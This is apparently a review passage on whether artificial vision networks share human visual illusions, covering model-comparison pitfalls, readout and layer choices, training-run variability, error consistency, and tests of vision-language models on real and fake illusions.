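Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish tools, such as statistical tests, which help scientists study something, from models, which are concrete versions of theories. They also separate statistical models, which only need to give the right output for each input, from mechanistic models, whose parts are supposed to cause the behaviour. A mechanistic model of early vision might combine filters with a stage that adjusts them to the local contrast, and a researcher can test each part.

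They regard current networks as at best statistical models of vision, because the behaviour of millions of connections is too hard to interpret. But they consider networks very useful for exploring what learning can achieve. They cite the gloss study, which showed that a network can learn a dimension like perceived gloss from images alone. This shows that certain ingredients are sufficient, which matters if the alternative theory says they couldn't be, but it doesn't show that people use them.

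A simpler network does not necessarily explain more. Morimoto and colleagues' single gloss filter is much easier to inspect than the PixelVAE, but it was trained directly on people's judgments, whereas the PixelVAE suggests where those judgments might come from.

### Different mechanisms, one error

Several unrelated computations can make a grey square look lighter on a dark background. A network may do it by estimating reflectance or by removing blur, and an experimenter may get the same result by ranking the patch against others in similar surroundings. Saha and Alvarez's U-Net reproduced the Kanizsa square without feedback, whereas Pang and colleagues' network did so only with feedback. When two networks produce the same illusion by different mechanisms, at most one of them can share the human mechanism, and possibly neither does.

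A shared illusion is strong evidence of a shared mechanism only if networks with other mechanisms seldom show it. Kraus and colleagues found the scintillating grid illusion in 41 of 51 networks, or 80%. If hardly any of these networks work like human vision, and any network that does would show the illusion, then finding it in a new network multiplies the odds that the network works like human vision by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. If only one unrelated network in ten showed the illusion, the factor would be 10. That larger factor holds only for a network chosen in advance, because a researcher who tries ten unrelated networks has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that shows the illusion.

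Variants of an illusion provide stronger evidence about whether a mechanism is shared, because two different mechanisms that produce the same response to the original figure may respond differently to a variant. PredNet and people, for example, responded differently to bars that fade from one colour to another.

Bowers and colleagues make a similar point about upside-down faces. Yovel and colleagues trained networks to tell apart equal numbers of human faces and birds of one species, and inversion harmed recognition of both about equally. Most studies of people find a larger effect for faces, even among experts on another category. Yovel and colleagues suggest that birdwatchers are still more expert at faces than at birds. If so, expertise would explain the effect in people as it does in the networks, but confirming this requires evidence about birdwatchers.

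### A readout can create an illusion or hide it

Ward, Biscione and colleagues, and Jang and Sinha all looked for size illusions in networks trained to classify photographs. They used different readouts and got different results, and Jang and Sinha's own two methods gave conflicting results. The studies also used different networks, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between studies comes from the readouts.

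An invented example shows how much a decoder's training can matter. Let *s* be the size of a circle, and let *c* be +1 when large circles surround it and −1 when small ones do. One unit in a network responds with *s* plus random noise of variance 0.01. Another responds with *s* − 0.2*c* and no noise, which reproduces the human illusion.

A decoder trained on circles without surrounds (*c* = 0) relies entirely on the second unit, because that unit is perfectly accurate on these circles. The decoder then underestimates the size of a circle among large ones by 0.2. If the circles' sizes vary widely, a decoder trained on circles with both kinds of surround minimises its error by putting a weight of 0.8 on the first unit and 0.2 on the second. The illusion shrinks to 0.04, although the network is unchanged.

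Biscione and colleagues trained their decoder with other circles in the picture, which may teach it to ignore units that the surroundings affect. Linsley and colleagues trained theirs on gratings without a contrasting surround, so nothing in its training taught it to discount the surroundings. Both choices are valid, but the first tests whether the network contains an accurate estimate, and the second tests whether a rule learned from simple pictures fails in context.

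The choice of layer has a similar effect. Ranka and Chopra measured an effect size of 0.38 at the bottleneck of a denoising U-Net, but less than 0.2 in most of the layers they used to estimate what its skip connections carry. They suggest that the network rebuilds the picture mainly from the skip connections, which would explain why the signal never reaches the output. A test of the output alone would therefore find no illusion. In Guo and colleagues' study, middle layers best predicted people's judgments of frontal synthetic faces, while late layers best predicted their judgments of photorealistic ones. Choosing the best layer for each test can therefore make a network look like a single good model even when no one layer matches people on every test.

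### The luck of one training run

Four of the ten PredNets that differed only in their random starting weights showed the coloured snakes rotating in the direction humans see. Suppose two kinds of network both have a 40% chance of showing an illusion. A researcher who trains one copy of each will see a difference between them 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) and may attribute it to the training objective. With ten copies of each, the numbers showing the illusion would differ by five or more only about 4% of the time.

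Testing untrained copies of a network is as important as testing repeated ones. Ranka and Chopra concede that they can't fully attribute the trained transformer's score to its training, because untrained transformers varied so much. Bowers and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a network that seemed to develop human-like colour categories by learning to recognise objects, since an untrained network showed some of the same effect.

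Guo and colleagues trained three copies of each face network but compared only one with people. They used another to simulate human answers while designing the faces, and kept the third to check the method. Their 12 sets of faces show how much the result varies across pictures, but not across training runs. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) counts each random starting state as one replicate. It compares 20 pairs of untrained and pretrained networks and averages over the other repeated measurements within each network.

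### The best fit can be the wrong model

Researchers often fit each network's responses to human data before comparing networks, because even a good model's units may need different weights. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the network that fits best is the right one. They used model recovery, which creates artificial data from a known source and checks whether the analysis identifies that source.

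They fitted each of 20 networks, which varied in architecture and objective, to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The fit multiplied the network's activity by a matrix with a separate weight for every pair of units. They then made each network's simulated answers as variable as people's. In each simulation, one network generated artificial choices, all 20 were fitted afresh to those choices, and the one that best predicted new choices was selected. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data.

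The analysis identified the true source less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. It repeatedly attributed other networks' data to one network, a ResNet-50 trained with captions. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

Avitan and Golan added ten more networks and checked only whether the best-fitting network had the right kind of objective (supervised, unsupervised or trained with captions). It did in 73.7% of simulations, and it had the right type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3%. So the best-fitting network had the wrong kind of objective about a quarter of the time, even though the true source was among the candidates, which it never is with human data.

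Fitting different networks to the same human data removes some of the differences between them. The networks whose responses had to change most were the hardest to identify as the source of the data. Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. Avitan and Golan recommend using new pictures, especially ones on which the networks disagree, and limiting the fit more tightly. Their simulations cover one task, and it is unknown how much the problem affects brain recordings.

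Illusion studies run less risk of training people's errors into a network when they don't fit it to human data. Storrs and colleagues placed their boundary using the true gloss labels, so their readout could not learn those errors. The risk is greatest for the large comparisons in the previous section that fitted networks to brain activity or similarity judgments.

### Why the question may have no answer

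The invented two-weight network from the opening section shows why "objective or architecture?" can be the wrong question. We can combine each of two objectives with each of two architectures and measure the difference between the network's outputs for the two equal greys, in doublings of reflectance or luminance.

| | With a connection from the surround | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate reflectance | 0.67 | 0 |
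| Report luminance | 0 | 0 |

Changing the objective removes the illusion entirely if the architecture has the connection and has no effect otherwise. A researcher who tested only the architecture with the connection would conclude that the objective fully explains the illusion, while one who tested only the other architecture would conclude that the objective is irrelevant. Analysis of variance divides the variation among the four cells into the average effect of the objective, the average effect of the architecture, and their interaction, which is whatever the two average effects leave unexplained. In this table, each accounts for exactly a third of the total.

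Adding the training images, with either varying or constant light, as another factor gives eight combinations, only one of which produces the illusion. Each factor alone accounts for a seventh of the variation, and the interactions account for the other four sevenths. The architecture limits which solutions a network can reach, the objective favours some of them, and the images determine which of those score well.

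Training objective and training data also interact in real networks. In part of their study, Guo and colleagues crossed two objectives, identifying faces and reconstructing them, with two training sets, synthetic faces and photographs. On the controversial frontal faces, their published gaps imply that identification scored about 0.12 higher than reconstruction (on a rescaled correlation) among networks trained on synthetic faces. Among networks trained on photographs, the two objectives scored about the same.

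The categories of objective and architecture are also imprecise. *From Images to Perception* (2025) reports that when one architecture was trained to remove different amounts of noise, its agreement with average human ratings rose until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1 and then fell. A "denoising" model can therefore match human ratings well or poorly, depending on the noise level. Some objectives also need particular architectures. The PixelVAE's objective requires a stream that has no access to the pixel it predicts, so training an ordinary ResNet on it would mean rebuilding the network.

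### Crossing every objective with every architecture

A crossed design would measure the separate effects and the interaction. Researchers could choose four objectives, for example labelling objects, reconstructing images, removing noise and estimating reflectance. They could cross these with a plain convolutional network, the same network with feedback, a U-Net and a transformer. Ten copies of each of the 16 combinations make 160 networks. All would train on the same rendered scenes, because photographs don't come with the true reflectance that one of the objectives needs. The score of each copy then splits into

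average + effect of objective + effect of architecture + interaction + variation between copies

The last term shows how large the other effects must be to count. Training on a second set of images as well would double the number of networks and show whether the effects depend on the training images. Guy and colleagues trained 1,224 face networks, so training this many small networks is practical.

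Existing studies have carried out parts of this design. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the size of one kind of transformer, the amount of training and the type of image. All three affected similarity to the brain, separately and in combination, but all the networks were trained with the same self-supervised method. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) changed one factor at a time. One comparison used 25 copies of ResNet-50 trained for different tasks on the same images, and another used seven transformers that differed only in the captioned images they were trained on. No single factor explained why networks develop similar representations, but changing one factor at a time can't reveal interactions between factors.

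Researchers comparing networks also have to choose training recipes. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 networks for a study of fragmented objects, on sets ranging from about 500 images to full collections. They used one recipe for most architectures and the original developers' recipes for two others. A common recipe may suit some architectures better than others, but with separate recipes, differences between architectures may come from the recipes. Researchers could train some networks both ways to see whether the ranking changes.

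Researchers using a crossed design would also need to fix the readout before seeing any results, apply it to untrained copies of the networks, and compare the direction of each error with people's. The shares of variation credited to objective and architecture could mislead on their own, because they describe only the range of networks included. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) examined one-sided confusions, in which an observer mistakes one category for another more often than the reverse. All 15 architectures tested were more one-sided than people, whatever their training method. A crossed design built from such networks would divide up the differences among them without including one that resembles people, so the results should also report how far each combination is from the human judgments.

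If every architecture developed an illusion under one objective and none did under the others, that objective would be a good candidate for why people have the illusion. The result would reveal little about the brain's circuits, since the illusion would have appeared in every architecture. If only the networks with feedback developed it, whatever their objective, we could hypothesize that the illusion arises through feedback in people too. Experimenters could test this by flashing a second picture immediately after the first to disrupt the feedback, and checking whether the illusion weakens.

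## Whether trustworthy vision systems should share human errors

Even if researchers find out what causes a network to show a human illusion, developers still have to decide whether they want the illusion. People can come to trust a vision system because it is accurate, or because it behaves predictably and they know when to rely on it. These aims can conflict, because a system that is right where people are wrong will sometimes surprise them.

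### Checking and delegating

Suppose a reviewer sorts 1,000 images into two categories and gets 100 wrong. If machine A gets the same 100 wrong, it and the reviewer both fail on 10% of the images. If machine B also gets 100 wrong, but its errors are independent of the reviewer's, the two both fail on only about 10 images, or 1%.

The hospital or factory could use either machine in two ways. The machine could check the reviewer, with both judging every image and a specialist who is always right settling their disagreements. Or it could save the reviewer work by judging every image except those that look hard to the reviewer, who sends them to the specialist. Suppose those are the 100 images that the reviewer would have got wrong.

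| Use | Machine | Images for the specialist | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | A (same errors) | 0 | 100 |
| Checking | B (independent errors) | 180 | 10 |
| Delegating | A (same errors) | 100 | 0 |
| Delegating | B (independent errors) | 100 | 90 |

Machine A is useless as a check but ideal for delegation, because the reviewer can tell where it will fail. That advantage depends on the reviewer noticing which images are hard. People usually don't notice when an illusion is misleading them, since the two grey squares simply look different. If all 100 of the reviewer's errors were illusions like this, no images would go to the specialist, and delegating to either machine would leave 100 errors. Using Machine B as a check would still cut the errors to 10. Illusions are therefore among the worst human errors for a machine to share.

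### How many errors people and networks share

Real networks fall between A and B. Error consistency, the score that Geirhos and colleagues used, measures where. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calculates it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa (*κ*). Machine A has a *κ* of 1 with the reviewer, and machine B has a *κ* of 0. When both observers err on 10% of images, independent errors would make them agree on 82%, and rearranging the earlier calculation gives

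share of images that both get wrong = 0.01 + 0.09*κ*

*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those that networks usually train on, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people. At those values, the reviewer and the machine would both fail on 2.35% to 5.05% of images. Someone who assumed independent errors would expect 1%, so the check would miss two to five times as many errors as expected. The overlap is also too small for people to predict the machine's errors from their own.

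A machine can have a low *κ* even if people also make all of its errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that *κ* can't be high when two observers differ much in accuracy, and that it is undefined when both are perfect. If a reviewer errs on 10% of images and the machine errs on only 2%, all of which also fool the reviewer, *κ* is just 0.31. As networks become more accurate than people, *κ* will tend to fall even if people share all of the networks' remaining errors.

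Small samples also make the score unreliable. If two observers each get 10 of 100 images wrong, one shared error gives a *κ* of 0, and three give 0.22. Chance alone would produce three or more shared errors about 6% of the time.

### Robustness and whole shapes

The case for human-like vision rests mostly on what people do well. They recognise objects in sketches, in silhouettes and behind obstacles, where networks often fail. Some human errors come from the same abilities.

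Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested one such ability with what they call Frankensteins, pictures of objects taken apart and put back together the wrong way. York University's *Study* (2022), the news release on the experiment, reports that the scrambled objects confused people but not the networks. The objects kept all their local features, and the networks evidently needed little more. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers trial by trial, and changes to training and architecture meant to make them more brain-like did not make them sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

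The networks gave more correct answers here, but the people's confusion shows that people use the whole shape, which matters when parts of an object are hidden. Elder gives the example of a busy street, where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians block one another, so a driver sees them as fragments. A safety monitor that can't group the fragments might misjudge the risk to a cyclist. The experiment didn't test street scenes, so it can't show how often that would happen.

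Many tests of shape recognition use pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network can seem to rely on shape in these tests merely because it recognises textures badly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures that arrange the same local textures into different objects. The researchers scored 86 models, giving credit only when a model recognised both pictures in a pair. A network that responds only to local texture gives the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at most one right and scores 0.

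Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks in 2026. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The altered versions were black silhouettes, patches of texture with no outline, or arrays of small objects that kept the details but lost the overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Silhouettes test only part of human shape perception, though. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that shading and internal contours also convey shape.

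Researchers disagree about the remedy. Kayyam (2026), who works for the AI chip company BrainChip, blames the architecture in *CNNs Don't See Shape* and argues that more data won't stop purely feedforward convolutional networks from relying on texture. Elder suspects the objective and suggests training networks on a broader range of tasks than naming objects. The experiments on fragmented outlines suggest that training images matter too, since the models that came close to people had trained on billions of them. That doesn't refute Kayyam's narrower claim about one type of network. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, treat it as an open question whether any current architecture perceives whole shapes as people do.

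### Training towards human judgments

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and more human-like, which suggests the two can go together. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested the link in the other direction. They trained networks on human judgments and then measured their robustness.

A large pretrained "teacher" network, fitted to imitate both people's choices on the odd-one-out task and their uncertainty about those choices, agreed with people 61.7% of the time, close to the ceiling of about 67%.

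The researchers then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, drew sets of three from them, and had the teacher assign a probability to each possible answer. They trained other networks to match these probabilities by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 when the two sets match, and about 0.20 if the teacher gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other network gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This procedure lets the researchers make as many training examples as they want from a limited set of human answers.

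On new questions about broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, the networks' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. People agreed with one another only 62% of the time, but the networks had to match the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's. On these questions, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and the time people took to answer also rose, from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. That could help with delegation, because a reviewer who hesitates over an image could expect the network to be uncertain too.

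The trained networks were also more robust:

- **One labelled example per category.** Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one network did 2.7 times as well on photographs of pets.
- **Shifted images.** Accuracy improved on all four benchmarks that test a network on different subgroups of a category than it trained on.
- **Misleading photographs.** On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

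This is good evidence, because the gains appeared in networks first trained with several different objectives. But the networks learned from human judgments that can't be errors, since there is no physical fact about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They learned how people group things: one network had represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit with matching textures or backgrounds, and after training it represented them as similar to other animals. The study therefore supports teaching networks human categories, but it provides no evidence that sharing human illusions makes them more robust.

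Part of the gain may also come from the teacher, a large network with knowledge of its own. Comparing networks taught by the same teacher before and after it was fitted to human data would separate this effect from that of the fitting. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe the method as a way to make models "more helpful, robust and reliable". The benchmark results most directly support "robust".

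### When the job is to measure the scene

A vision system built to measure something should not share human errors. For gloss, the ResNet18 that came closest to the true reflectance agreed poorly with people. A factory would need that network to check whether a coating meets its specification, but one trained on people's answers to predict whether customers will find the coating shiny.

In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that some illusions are worth building into AI systems. Their main example is the Mach band illusion, which exaggerates the contrast at a border between light and dark. It helps radiologists look for subtle differences between neighbouring tissues, and Yang and colleagues suggest that similar mechanisms may help AI too.

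The argument is weaker for a program that reads the pixel values directly. Suppose two tissues differ by 2 grey levels, and each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. A person may struggle to see the step. A program that averages 400 pixels on each side of a suspected border measures the difference with a standard error of 0.28, so it detects the step easily without exaggerating it. Sharpened borders still make sense in a picture that the program prepares for a radiologist to view.

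Yang and colleagues describe converging road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so they slow down. A driverless car that shared the illusion would misjudge its own speed, but one that could predict its effect on people would be prepared for the car ahead to brake. People also tend to see faint patterns as moving more slowly. A camera with the same tendency would underestimate speed in fog when the driver did, like machine A in the checking example.

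### Machines that work beside people

In a York University experiment on the motion aftereffect, people and monkeys misjudged the position of a still object, while networks barely did. The research team sees this gap as a challenge for machine vision. Neuroscience News claims more in its summary, stating that AI systems need such history-dependent computations to work "safely and intuitively alongside humans". Kohitij Kar, the senior researcher, says that experiments like this one can help researchers build better, more brain-like systems.

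The first of two problems with the safety argument is that the effect is small. Yakubovskaya and colleagues measured a shift of at most 0.20° in people, which is about 2 millimetres at arm's length and 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres. A robot reaching for a cup needs the cup's true position, and a person handing it over will rarely notice a 2-millimetre discrepancy.

Second, a robot that shares a visual mechanism with a person won't necessarily make the same errors. If the person has watched traffic move to the right while the robot faced a wall, only the person will misjudge the position of the next object. To predict where the person sees the object, the robot needs a model of what that person has been looking at, and it can keep its own estimate correct.

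The same distinction applies to language. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, give the example of a person who asks about "the larger red circle" in the Ebbinghaus illusion, where both circles are the same size. A machine that only measures the circles can't tell which one the person means. It could if it knew how the circles look to people, without being fooled itself.

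### Illusions reported where none exist

Shinozaki and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, can distinguish how a figure looks from how it is. They drew well-known illusions and altered them to make fake ones, in which the apparent difference is real. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the circle that looks larger is larger. They also made control pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. For each picture, they asked one multiple-choice question about the actual property and one about the apparent property.

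In an online experiment with 52 people, the pictures worked as intended except those for the Ponzo illusion, which the researchers dropped. That left 14 kinds of illusion and 112 pictures. The table shows how often the models and people answered both questions correctly. For the models, the last two rows include only fakes whose genuine version the model got right (21 pictures for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5).

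| Picture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | 75% | 61% | 63% |
| Its control | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Fake illusion | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Its control | 52% | 12% | 100% |

GPT-4o does not understand illusions better than people do, although it seems to when judged on the genuine illusions alone. For most of the fakes, both models answered that the figures looked different but were really the same, which is true only of the famous versions. Shinozaki and colleagues conclude that the models may be relying on what they had learned about illusions instead of on the picture.

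The control pictures support that conclusion for GPT-4o, which did much better once the misleading surroundings were gone, but not for Claude 3.5. For 15 of the 17 control pictures, Claude still answered that the figures looked different but were the same, although nothing in the pictures resembled an illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest a bias towards answering "the same". The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because contrasting how a figure looks with how it is hints at an illusion. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the models grasp the difference between "appears" and "is".

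Two other results suggest the same. Ullman reported in 2024 that vision-language models identify illusions where there are none, though he interpreted their free-form answers himself and tested no people for comparison. Yang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o and Qwen mistook a figure of two arcs for an illusion, although one arc really is longer.

A model that answers this way makes a mistake about the scene that people don't make. It would still look accurate and human-like if tested only on famous figures, so a fair test has to include altered versions.

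Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and newer models may do better on the fakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recognition errors in descriptions of pictures fell over the years, and that multimodal language models seldom left out objects they had recognised. But the remaining errors can still be surprising, so a more accurate system is not necessarily easier to predict. In one scene, an older system mistook a doorway for a mirror, and Google's Gemini mistook a lamp for a second gun.

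### What to change for each aim

| Aim | What to change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the scene | Objective: train on true values | Good for gloss, but mostly from rendered images |
| Predict what people will see | Data: collect people's judgments and train on them | Good for gloss, and limited to the kinds of picture collected |
| Handle altered images | Objective: adversarial training or human similarity judgments | Good, with gains in many networks |
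| Recognise whole shapes | Architecture, broader tasks or many more images | Unsettled |
| Reproduce the motion aftereffect | Architecture with a lasting state, trained on long videos | No direct test |
| Check a human reviewer | Data: use labels that don't come from reviewers | Follows from the arithmetic, but rarely measured |

A developer who wants both accuracy and predictability could give one system two outputs, one for the true value and one for the value people are likely to report. An inspection camera might rate a bumpy panel as 40% reflective and predict that people will judge it to be 60%. The operator could use the difference to see where to expect a disagreement and why. Each output needs its own test, because a network can have an illusion-like internal signal that never reaches its output. The size of the predicted illusion also needs checking. Yang and colleagues report that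 Kubota and colleagues trained networks on human judgments of illusions and found that some of the networks exaggerated the illusions.

None of this shows how well people work with such systems. Baker and Elder, Muttenthaler and colleagues, and Yakubovskaya and colleagues compared people with networks but did not study people using them. Researchers could give reviewers two equally accurate machines, one with human-like errors and one without, and count the errors that remain when reviewers use each machine for checking and for delegating.

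For catching errors, the source of the training labels may matter more than the network's architecture. A machine trained on radiologists' readings will learn the mistakes those radiologists share, whatever its architecture. Training on biopsy results does not teach it those mistakes, though it may still miss tumours that are hard for any observer to see.
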